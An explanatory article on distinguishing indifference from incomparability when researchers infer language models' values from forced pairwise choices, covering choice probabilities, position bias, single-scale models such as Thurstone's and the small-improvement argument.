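# Detecting incomparability in AI choices through abstention, cycles and small-improvement tests

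## What is the difference between finding two options equal and being unable to compare them?

In decision theory, a chooser is indifferent between two options if it ranks them as equal. The options are incomparable for a chooser that neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them as equal. Economists and philosophers have debated this distinction for decades, mostly with people in mind. It now matters for research on language models because researchers ask these models to choose between thousands of pairs of options and infer a system of values from the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. When a model chooses each option in a pair about half the time, the paper treats the result as indifference, but incomparability or noise could produce the same result.

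Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" only to mean that a model's choices look as if some ordering of the options had generated them. This usage implies nothing about the model's inner experience or the mechanism inside it.

### Four relations between two options

Suppose a fund can pay for one of two projects. Option A restores 10 hectares of wetland, and option B restores 10 damaged paintings. Each has a slightly better version that is otherwise the same. A+ restores 11 hectares, and B+ restores 11 paintings.

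Formal treatments usually start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≽. In *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, Hamadi and Kaci (2019) derive the other preference relations by checking whether ≽ holds in each direction between two options.

| Is A at least as preferred as B? | Is B at least as preferred as A? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A preferred (A ≻ B) |
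| No | Yes | B preferred (B ≻ A) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (A ~ B) |
| No | No | Incomparability (A ∥ B) |

A chooser is indifferent between two options if it considers each at least as good as the other, and finds them incomparable if it considers neither at least as good as the other. In both cases it has no strict preference, so an observer who sees only which option it names has little evidence for telling the two cases apart.

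Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. It rules out incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that economists commonly assume completeness, but that people often don't need it for everyday choices. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a utility theory parallel to the standard one can drop the assumption. A single-scale model cannot drop it, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

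Transitivity means that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. It is independent of completeness. A chooser may have no ranking between wetlands and paintings and still be transitive wherever a ranking exists; Hamadi and Kaci call such a structure a partial preorder. If A is a wetland that ties with B, and A+ is the same wetland with an extra hectare that makes it better than A, transitivity implies that A+ is also better than B. If A and B are incomparable, the chooser may still be unable to rank A+ against B.

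Philosophers and researchers use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to pairs where neither item is better and the two are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for the narrower case where no positive relation of value holds, because some philosophers defend a further relation called parity and others attribute the whole phenomenon to vagueness in the word "better". Hamadi and Kaci's broader use of "incomparable" doesn't depend on settling that dispute, so it is more convenient for describing choices.

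The difference matters in practice because it determines whether the fund has an exchange rate to trade at. If A and B tie, the fund can swap ten hectares for ten paintings without loss and use one hectare per painting as its rate at those quantities. If they are incomparable, no such rate exists, and any rate the fund or a model advising it uses is made up.

### How researchers collect a model's choices

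Most experiments use forced choice, in which the chooser must name one of two options, with no way to decline. Mazeika and colleagues present two options as observations about the state of the world, ask the model which implied state it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". The letters refer to positions in the question, so the wetland can be either A or B.

A language model generates text by drawing each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask repeatedly and count the answers. The choice probability p(A,B) is the share of forced choices between A and B in which the model picks A. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how freely the model departs from its most likely answer.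 At a temperature of zero it always gives that answer, so a model that leans 51 to 49 towards A would pick A every time.

They also swapped the order of the options and pooled the counts. If p₁ is the share of answers naming the wetland when it stands first, and p₂ the share when it stands second, then with equal numbers of questions in each order

p(A,B) = (p₁ + p₂) / 2.

Chawla and colleagues control for more than Mazeika and colleagues do. Each of their four tasks has 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs, and they give the model every pair in four wordings and both orders, with several samples of each. They label the options with randomly drawn letters to separate a habit of answering "A" from a habit of taking the first option. In Mazeika and colleagues' prompt, each letter always has the same position, so the two habits look the same. Chawla and colleagues discard any answer that matches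 neither label. They report that models frequently refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. Such a remark is at least a clue to why a pair splits evenly, but the win counts do not preserve it.

Some researchers skip the sampling and use the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. Dividing the probability of "A" by the sum of the two gives the figure that repeated sampling at temperature 1.0 would approach, without sampling error. This works for models that answer immediately. A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, so its first token is not its choice. Chawla and colleagues let such models finish and take the choice from the end. Either way, the result is one number for each pair and order.

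### What an even split can mean

If a model is forced to choose between A (the wetland) and B (the paintings) 100 times and picks each 50 times, it may rank the two projects as exactly equal and name either because it has to name one. It may also name either because it has no ranking of them. Or its answers may vary for reasons unrelated to any ranking, which is what "noise" means here.

Noise can hide a real preference. Suppose nine answers in ten are effectively coin tosses and the tenth follows a firm preference for the wetland. Then p(A,B) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Twenty answers would split 11 to 9 on average, which is hard to distinguish from chance, since a fair coin tossed twenty times gives 6 to 14 heads about 96 percent of the time. A larger sample would reveal this preference, but it would not separate indifference from incomparability. Ten thousand answers split exactly in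 half would fit both equally well, because both definitions concern the chooser's ranking, and neither implies anything about what a chooser without a strict preference will pick when forced to choose. For the same reason, an incomparable pair need not split evenly.

Another complication is position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the question. A model that always names the first option has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the pooled figure is exactly 0.5, whatever the options are. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes the same point about language models that choose between two texts. Across 27 runs, order decided the outcome for 8 to 84 percent of items, with a median of 40 percent. One model took the first text about 11 percent of the time, and another about 92 percent.

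Repeating a question in the same order does not reveal position bias. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, 493 requests repeated in identical form gave the same winner 98.6 percent of the time, but reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.8 percent of cases in one study and 8.5 percent in another. The model leaned slightly towards the second option in the first study and showed almost no average lean in the other, so researchers cannot correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount in every study. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is most pronounced when the two candidates are close in quality. This is a problem because telling ties from incomparability depends on pairs without a clear winner.

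When a model's verdict changes with the order of the options, researchers have to decide what to do with the pair. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a judge model that compares two candidate solutions in both orders; if the verdicts conflict, the procedure assigns the preference at random. This is reasonable enough for running a tournament, but it loses information about what the model did, because the record no longer distinguishes a systematic habit from random choice.

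Mazeika and colleagues go further and propose that a model gives a constant letter to express indifference when it has no other way to do so. On pairs without a confident winner, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B" (both are 2024 models). As evidence, the researchers report that their statistical models of value predict held-out choices markedly better when they average over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into 50–50. They also report that GPT-4o, asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" in both orders, but chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car in both orders when it fell to $1,000.

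This evidence counts against the idea that the model is merely answering by position, because its answers follow the options once the stakes change enough. But it does not establish indifference. Averaging would assign 50–50 to an incomparable pair as well as to a tied one, so the better fit doesn't help distinguish them. A chooser with no ranking of the car against any sum between, say, $2,000 and $8,000 would have given the same six answers. If the car were exactly tied with $3,000, then $3,100 would beat it, but the example doesn't test this because the next sum is more than three times the original.

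Economists have long asked whether choices can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell them apart from choice behaviour, contrary to the common belief that preferences revealed by choices must be complete. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, used data from a laboratory experiment and calls distinguishing them "a challenging task". Neither position supports drawing the distinction from a single split between A and B.

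### Conflict between values and missing information

A chooser can fail to rank A and B because it lacks relevant facts or because its values conflict. The question about the fund doesn't say where the wetland is or who painted the pictures. A model might split its answers because it lacks such facts, then consistently choose the wetland after learning that a rare bird breeds there. Or it might have every relevant fact and still have no way to weigh habitat against art. Only this second case is incomparability in the sense that matters here. In the first, the chooser may have a ranking but lack the facts to apply it.

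The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sorts gaps in a ranking by whether the chooser could close them. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which more knowledge or reflection would uncover. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing yet determines which one the chooser will reach. Some have none, typically because the two options' advantages are hard to compare on the same terms. The entry illustrates this last kind with an example similar to the wetland and the paintings, in which a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

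*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) formally distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A donor who cannot settle on how likely the restored wetland is to survive the next drought is indecisive in beliefs. A donor who is settled on the odds but values the options in several ways, some favouring nature and some favouring art, is indecisive in tastes. Either donor may end up without a preference between A and B.

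In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider programs that learn from human comparisons of their behaviour. The human judge can choose any of the four relations in the table above. They say a judge may answer "incomparable" because the data are incomplete, the request is ambiguous or the judge is somehow irrational, or because objectives conflict, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. They study only conflicts between objectives. They observe that existing methods discard incomparable pairs without distinguishing between the two kinds of cause.

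Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) study a pure case of missing information in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They give a model some of a person's preferences and ask about the rest. If the person prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it follows that she prefers *a* to *c*. If the stated comparisons form no chain between two items, the correct reply is that the information given doesn't settle which she prefers. This reply reflects a gap in the prompt. It is not evidence of how the model itself ranks the items, and the person may well have a definite ranking.

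As a precaution, an experimenter can put the relevant facts into the question and see whether the model's answers remain split. This helps, but no question can supply every fact. Some philosophers hold that options which seem incomparable are actually comparable, and seem otherwise only because we know too little about them. They can always attribute a persistent split to a missing fact. That explanation is harder to defend when the question specifies the location, the artist, the cost and the chance of success, and the answers are still split.

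## Why does a single scale of value hide incomparability?

Researchers who have collected thousands of choice probabilities usually summarise them with a model that places every option on one scale of value. Such a model cannot leave two options unranked, so it represents an incomparable pair as a tie, a preference or an error.

### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

The simplest single-scale model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each option one number. If the wetland A has the value a and the paintings B have the value b, then

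p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Only the difference between the values matters. A difference of 1 gives a choice probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. To get from choices to values, researchers run the formula backwards:

a − b = ln( p(A,B) / (1 − p(A,B)) ).

For an even split the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a = b.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927) is older and slightly richer. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which puts forced-choice questions about teaching to language models, names it as the theoretical foundation of the method. Each option has a bell curve of possible values, with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion the chooser in effect draws one value for A and one for B, then names the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, and

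p(A,B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ(z) equals one half only when z is 0, so an even split implies equal means, whatever the variances are.

Each option appears in many comparisons, and its value has to fit all of them. If A beats most of the options that beat B, the fitted scale may place A above B, and an even split in direct choices between A and B then counts as error.

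Treating the split between A and B as a tie also constrains how they compare with other options. If a = b in the Bradley–Terry model, an option that beats A 80 percent of the time must also beat B 80 percent of the time, and A+ must beat B exactly as often as it beats A. Incomparable options need not follow this pattern. Without direct choices between A+ and B, the fitted model's result for that pair is only an assumption.

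### What *Utility Engineering* measured

Mazeika and colleagues applied the Thurstone model to 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. In the main text they report 18 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, but in an appendix they list 28 open-weight models.

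Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to practically ask about each one. The researchers therefore started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the model to the answers. They then added pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted, and repeated. This concentrates the questions on close pairs, where even splits are most likely. The raw answers to those questions would be a good place to look for incomparability, but the researchers used them to place the outcomes on the scale more precisely.

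Researchers used a language model's average confidence in its preferences as a proxy for completeness. Confidence is high when the model repeatedly chooses the same outcome, regardless of which option comes first. Average confidence rose with capability, which they measured by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The transitivity test measured the probability of a cycle in random triples of outcomes. That probability fell sharply as models grew, to below 1 percent for the largest. A model that answered by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic.

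The Thurstone model also predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. Linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, recovered the fitted values better in larger models too. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models get larger.

### Why decisive answers do not establish completeness

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the standard way, but their proxy for it, confidence, measures something else. A chooser that ranks all 500 outcomes as exactly equal is complete by this definition, yet it would show the lowest possible confidence if it answered at random. A chooser that has no ranking of wetlands against paintings, but always names the wetland when forced to choose, would show the highest confidence.

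The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They say that decisive answers could still be arranged at random, and they use the transitivity test to address this. But a lack of cycles doesn't rule out incomparability either. Suppose a chooser ranks wetlands by area and sets of paintings by number, has no ranking across the two kinds, and names the wetland whenever it has to choose between them. Its answers contain no cycles and never vary. The fitted scale puts every wetland above every set of paintings and predicts every answer correctly, although half of the rankings it assigns to the chooser may be invented.

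Larger language models may have more complete rankings, or they may more consistently follow some habit for settling unranked pairs. Confidence would rise in either case.

One way to test this is to offer a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models also reply "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models chose one of these replies between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. Training may have taught them to sound cautious, so these replies do not prove that the models lack a ranking. They do show that a model that gives a definite answer when forced to can give a neutral one if that is allowed.

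*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a smaller effect in tests of social bias. Adding a neutral option rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points, and when models chose a side, their choices closely matched those they made under forced choice. So forcing an answer does not seem to create the overall lean in these tests. But this lean is an average over many questions, so it can stay the same whatever the neutral answers mean for a particular pair.

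### Where the evidence disappears

Forced-choice wording is the first thing that hides incomparability. A model that would otherwise have replied that the two options cannot be compared has to pick one or disobey. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of people, where a forced answer from someone who is conflicted or indifferent counts as much as a firm judgment.

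Some models do disobey, and researchers then need a rule for replies they cannot read as a choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the Thurstone approach to seven language models and gave each unparseable reply as half a vote to each option. Suppose a model faces the wetland and the paintings 100 times, refuses 40 times, and picks each option 30 times. Then

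p(A,B) = (30 + 40/2) / 100 = 0.5.

The 40 refusals, which were the best clue that something other than a tie was going on, have become 20 votes for each side. The same rule produces the same number from very different behaviour:

| Behaviour in 100 trials, half in each order | Votes for A | Votes for B | p(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random and happens to split evenly | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Always names the first option | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
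| Refuses 40 times, picks A 30 times and B 30 times | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Always picks A under one wording and B under another, 50 trials each | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Refuses every time | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

The half-vote rule has a reasonable motive, since a refusal gives no direction and the rule favours neither option. Dropping the refusals also gives an even split in the worked example, because each option gets 30 of the 60 remaining answers. The two rules give different results when the remaining answers favour one option. With 40 refusals, 45 choices of A and 15 of B, the probability of choosing A is 0.65 with half votes and 0.75 with refusals dropped. The gap between A and B on the Bradley–Terry scale is then 0.62 with half votes and 1.10 with refusals dropped. The treatment of refusals changes the measured strength of the preference, and the refusals can't be seen in either figure. Reporting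 the counts of A, B and refusals for each pair, instead of one probability, would preserve this information.

Zhou and Ackerman also set the temperature to zero when they collected choices. They say this matches the earlier protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 for most experiments. At zero, an even split arises mainly when the answer changes with the order of the options or when replies can't be parsed. The fitted scale doesn't record either of these causes.

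The Thurstone model can also hide incomparability in its variances. Suppose a language model always prefers more paintings to fewer, but chooses the wetland half the time when the alternative is any number of paintings from 5 to 20. No single mean for the wetland can equal the means of both 5 and 20 paintings. Giving the wetland a large variance can improve the fit by pulling its predicted choice probabilities towards one half. If two means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted probability of choosing the option with the higher mean is 0.76. Raising one standard deviation to 5 reduces it to 0.58.

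A large variance could equally come from ordinary noise. The variance is also assigned to a single option, although incomparability is a relation between two. The same inflated variance therefore applies when the wetland is compared with a slightly smaller wetland, a choice the model may make without hesitation. The fitted variance has to be a compromise between the two kinds of comparison, which makes the wetland look like an option of uncertain value.

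Averaging over prompts removes another clue. A model that picks the wetland 90 percent of the time under one wording and 10 percent under another averages 50 percent, the same as a model that chooses at random under both. Pooling several consistent rankings can even create a cycle that none of them contains. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, grammar, wording and labels of the questions and found that the fitted values stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. But a correlation over a long list of outcomes can stay high while some close pairs reverse, and those are the pairs that matter for incomparability.

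Later steps in the analysis can remove still more:

- Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional final step that fills in pairs nobody asked about. Where the fitted scale predicts a winner with enough confidence, the prediction enters the data as if it were an answer, and the researchers refit the scale.
- In a test of patience, they asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later, fitted a smooth curve to the answers, and called the sum at its midpoint the "indifference point". A model with no ranking over a wide range of sums would give a shallow curve, which still has a midpoint. They excluded models without consistent curves from the main analysis.
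- *Mind the Gap* removed the neutral answers it had collected before building its rankings, because they would have created too many ties for the correlations it wanted to compute.

Each choice makes sense for building a ranking, but together they make the finished ranking poor evidence that the chooser's own preferences were complete.

### How a rational chooser can look noisy

Even with careful record-keeping, forced choice can turn incomparability into noise before anybody processes the data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a result of this kind for the case where a machine tries to learn from a person's choices.

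The person has two scales of value. In the running example, one could measure what a project does for nature and the other what it does for art. Let d₁ be A's advantage over B on the first scale and d₂ its advantage on the second. If both are positive, she prefers A. If they have opposite signs, the options are incomparable for her.

When somebody forces her to choose anyway, she combines the scales with a weight w between 0 and 1 and picks A if

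w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ > 0.

She has no fixed weight, so she draws a new one each time from a distribution with mean t. A parameter s controls how tightly the weights cluster around t. For large s the distribution is approximately a bell curve with standard deviation τ = √(t(1 − t)/s). The weighted sum then has mean t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂ and standard deviation τ|d₁ − d₂|, which gives

p(A,B) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ).

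This has the same form as the Thurstone formula. The numerator looks like a difference between two values on a single scale, and the denominator looks like noise. An observer who sees only her choices would describe her as having one scale and making mistakes, although she has made none.

Choices between incomparable options can range from an even split to near unanimity. Suppose t = 0.5 and s = 100, so that τ = 0.05, and the wetland is worse for art by 1. If it is better for nature by 1, she splits evenly. If it is better by 1.2, she picks it about 82 percent of the time, which looks like a moderate preference. If it is better by 3, she picks it practically every time. The options are incomparable in all three cases because each is better on one scale.

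The formula still leaves one detectable pattern in her choices. When A is better on both scales, every weight favours it, so she always picks it. Her choices therefore look noisy only when each option is better on one scale, and the amount of noise depends on the pair. A model with the same noise for every pair cannot represent this pattern, and Thurstone's model can only approximate it because it assigns variances to single options.

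Benavoli and colleagues distinguish incomparability, which involves a conflict between scales, from a simpler limitation in which a chooser has one scale but cannot detect small differences on it. Such a chooser sometimes names the worse option when forced to answer, but if she were allowed to say that she cannot tell, she could abstain whenever the difference is below her threshold. Some statistical models include this third response, but an abstention alone doesn't show whether the cause is conflicting scales or a difference too small to detect.

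The result concerns an idealised person, and the formula assumes that her weights vary at random. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of settling incomparable pairs have a similar effect. The same problem can arise with a language model even if it doesn't contain two scales. If its choices behave as though the weights shifted between answers, fitting a single scale will make them look noisy. Benavoli and colleagues also conclude that current methods of aligning AI with human preferences are flawed from the start because they force annotators to choose. The mathematics supports a narrower claim. In their model, a machine certain of a person's values will not defer to her if her choices look noisy, and forced choice can make them look that way.

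### The case for single scales

Single scales remain popular because they predict choices well. Zhou and Ackerman fitted 28 scales, one for each combination of seven language models and four subjects: lives saved by religion, by country and by animal species, and political policies. They kept 5 percent of the pairs out of each fit and used the scale to predict the model's choices in those pairs. Accuracy averaged 94.4 percent, and the lowest was 88.9 percent. In the first three subjects, outcomes differ in the number of lives as well as in who is saved, which makes some comparisons easy. But accuracy averaged 92.1 percent for policies, which have no such numbers.

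Single-scale models are also simple. A Bradley–Terry model of 500 outcomes needs only 499 independent numbers to predict all 124,750 pairs, including pairs that nobody has asked about. These predictions would fail if a language model's choices were mostly random or cyclic, so their success is evidence of order in the choices. A researcher who only wants to know which option a language model will name under forced choice may need nothing more.

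A single scale can predict a model's choices accurately even when many pairs of options are incomparable. Suppose a tenth of all pairs are incomparable, and the scale predicts those no better than chance but gets every other pair right. Its accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 percent, about what Zhou and Ackerman found. Incomparable pairs that the model always settles the same way do not reduce accuracy at all, so the accuracy figure puts no upper limit on the number of incomparable pairs. Chawla and colleagues also report that several latent orderings predict language models' choices better than a single scale does.

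A scale that fits a model's questionnaire answers well may also reveal little about what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman asked language models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. The outcome ranked high on the model's fitted scale in one version and low in the other. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). Texts written with plain instructions to make an effort beat texts written without them in 76.8 percent of comparisons. These results suggest that the scale describes a regularity in forced choices, and that any wider reading needs separate evidence. They don't show that the outcomes were incomparable, since a model could rank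 outcomes without writing better for the ones it ranks highly.

The assumption that a model can compare all the goods on a scale matters most when researchers use the scale to calculate exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of different quantities of each good, then calculated how much of one good equals a given amount of another in value. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They exclude goods whose curves fit badly, which guards against erratic values within a single good but does not test whether the model has any ranking between two goods. Once both goods have a curve, the calculation produces an exchange rate whether or not the model has one.

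## What does a small improvement prove, and where can the argument fail?

A chooser that ranks the 10-hectare wetland A and the ten paintings B as exactly equal should prefer the 11-hectare wetland A+ to the paintings. Researchers can therefore test whether an even split between A and B reflects equality by offering a choice between A+ and B. Philosophers developed this reasoning into an argument that some options are incomparable, and most objections to it offer another explanation for why a chooser with no preference between A and B might still not prefer A+ to B.

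### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the small-improvement argument to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh quotes Ronald de Sousa's 1974 example of a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer $1,500 to her virtue, because she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. But she doesn't prefer the $1,500 to her virtue, so de Sousa concludes that the alternatives are incomparable. Joseph Raz (1986) used a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replaced the clarinettist with a philosopher and added $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

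With the wetland and the paintings, the argument runs as follows:

1. The chooser prefers neither A nor B.
2. It prefers A+ to A.
3. It does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If it ranked A and B as equal, it would prefer to B anything that it prefers to A.
5. It would therefore prefer A+ to B, which contradicts step 3.
6. So it does not rank A and B as equal, and by step 1 it prefers neither.

An experiment can test the first three steps. Step 4 is an assumption about how preferences fit together.

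Chang adds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, and that this respect must stay the same throughout the argument. If a chooser compares A+ with A by area and A+ with B by cultural importance, steps 2 and 3 are about different things. Some critics suspected such a shift in the career example, because a higher salary might make the job better only as a legal career. Chang replies that the argument also works within law, since a small raise for a public interest lawyer need not make that job a better legal career than one in corporate law. An experimenter can avoid the shift by asking the same question about every pair, such as which project would benefit the town more.

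### Testing with any third option

The improved wetland is one of many options that could show that A and B are not equal. If a chooser is indifferent between A and B, they are interchangeable in comparisons with every third option C:

A ≻ C exactly when B ≻ C, and C ≻ A exactly when C ≻ B.

A single C that breaks either condition rules out indifference. A+ is convenient because its relation to A is clear in advance. A 9-hectare wetland, A−, would also work. The chooser prefers A to A−, so if it were indifferent between A and B, it would also prefer B to A−.

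Eliaz and Ok use this kind of difference to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. To allow for it, they relax a standard rule of economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that rule, if a chooser would accept either A or B from one menu, and would accept one of them from another menu that includes both, it would also accept the other. Suppose the fund would accept either A or B when only those two are on offer. When A+ is added, the fund rejects A, since A+ is the same project with an extra hectare, but it would still accept B. This violates the rule, so an economist who keeps the rule has to call the fund inconsistent. Relaxing it allows the economist to infer that the fund was indecisive between A and B.

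A single forced choice doesn't reveal every option the chooser would have accepted. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) therefore applies Eliaz and Ok's method to choices that vary at random. It treats random choice from indifference as straightforward, and gives a more careful treatment of the case where the chooser may be either indifferent or indecisive.

The test can rule out a tie but cannot confirm one. Suppose the only other project on offer is a hospital that the fund prefers to both A and B. A and B then compare the same way with every other option, even if the fund has no ranking between them. A researcher who finds no option that separates A from B may not have tried the right one.

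### The transitivity assumption

Step 4 follows from transitivity. Suppose the chooser prefers A+ to A and ranks A and B as equal. Then A+ ranks at least as high as A, and A ranks at least as high as B, so A+ ranks at least as high as B. If B also ranked at least as high as A+, then A, being equal to B, would rank at least as high as A+. That contradicts the chooser's preference for A+ over A, so the chooser prefers A+ to B.

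Some versions of the argument don't mention transitivity. Messerli and Reuter, for example, write "A = B" and substitute one letter for the other. Raleigh objects that this treats indifference as identity. Two options a chooser ranks as equal are still different options, and the assumption that one can replace the other in every comparison implies the kind of transitivity step 4 needs.

Raleigh's larger point is that someone who assumes completeness can accept steps 1 to 3, infer that the chooser is indifferent between A and B, and conclude that its preferences are not transitive. The three observations show only that completeness and transitivity cannot both hold. Raleigh notes that Caspar Hare (2010) made the same logical point briefly in a footnote, but that the literature rarely mentions it.

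Philosophers usually defend transitivity with a "money pump". A chooser that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original option and less money. Critics reply that a chooser that foresees this can refuse to trade. Raleigh also observes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they give no reason to keep transitivity when one of the two must be given up. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that "better than" can fail to be transitive even when values never change, if those values have several dimensions that do not simply add up. Raleigh nonetheless has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness.

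A researcher who studies an actual chooser needs to know which condition that chooser satisfies, not which one rationality requires. Raleigh cites a study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people would violate transitivity in hard cases, so it would be unwise to assume it. The researcher can test for transitivity where the chooser has clear preferences, for instance among wetlands of different sizes. If its choices are transitive there, it is more reasonable to assume transitivity for harder pairs too, although the chooser may still violate it in those.

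### Differences too small to notice

Step 4 can also fail because a chooser cannot notice small differences. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), Luce developed a theory of preferences with this limitation. The simplest version gives every option a value u and the chooser a threshold δ. It prefers x to y only when

u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Suppose δ is 1 and the values are 10 for A, 10.5 for B and 11.2 for A+. The chooser notices the gap of 1.2 between A+ and A, so it prefers A+. It doesn't notice the gap of 0.5 between B and A or the gap of 0.7 between A+ and B, so it has no preference in either case. This produces all three observations, although every option has an exact place on a single scale.

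Luce uses "indifferent" for any pair whose difference falls below the threshold, which is why indifference in his theory is not transitive. This is looser than ranking two options as exactly equal. In the example, B has a slightly higher value than A. If both had the value 10, the chooser would prefer A+ to both or to neither, and the pattern could not arise. A small-improvement result is therefore still evidence against an exact tie, but it may reflect a difference that the chooser failed to notice.

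A second improvement can test this explanation. Let A++ be a wetland that the chooser prefers to A+, just as it prefers A+ to A. Each step exceeds δ, so A++ is more than 2δ above A. But if B is within δ of both A and A++, they are at most 2δ apart. A chooser that has no preference between B and any of the three wetlands therefore cannot have a single scale with one fixed threshold. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores versions of the argument with much larger improvements and presents them as seemingly more promising than the original.

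A defender of thresholds could answer that the threshold is higher when the options differ in kind, so the chooser can tell 10 hectares from 11 but needs a much larger difference in value to rank a wetland against a painting. This fits the choices, but it makes the original theory more complicated. Chang also distinguishes imperceptible differences from hard comparisons. A person may fail to taste one extra grain of sugar, but she can easily taste the difference between coffee and tea and may still judge that neither tastes better.

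A large enough improvement should eventually produce a preference. Chang argues that a superb example of one kind of thing is almost always better than a very poor example of another, whatever the kinds. If a chooser has no preference between ten restored paintings and a wetland of any size from one square metre to a whole river delta, it may be ignoring the wetland's size.

### Not knowing which option is better

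Donald Regan (1989) argues that nobody could be justified in accepting all three of the argument's observations. In a hard case, he says, a rational person should judge only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

Chang's first reply is that a person who has tasted both the coffee and the tea knows everything relevant to which tastes better to her, and her own judgment settles the matter. If she finds that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee, there seems to be no fact she has missed. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade while she drinks the tea. Chang answers by switching to an example of two dresses that the person can see side by side.

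Most important choices aren't matters of taste. As an example, Chang describes a committee that compares the past work of two philosophers. After reading everything, consulting experts and arguing at length, its members conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. They have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for the alternatives. Anyone who says they are wrong has to explain why careful people would make the same mistake so regularly.

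Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on judgments about any particular pair. Suppose that one extra dollar can never turn a wetland project from worse than the paintings into better than them. With enough money the wetland is better, and with little enough it is worse, so at some budget in between it must be neither. If the two projects were equal at that budget, 50 cents more would make the wetland better and 50 cents less would make it worse. Those two budgets are a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption, so the projects are not equal at that budget.

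These replies have limits when the chooser is a language model. The taste example depends on a person's authority over her own tastes, but a model's statement that neither option is better may not deserve the same trust.

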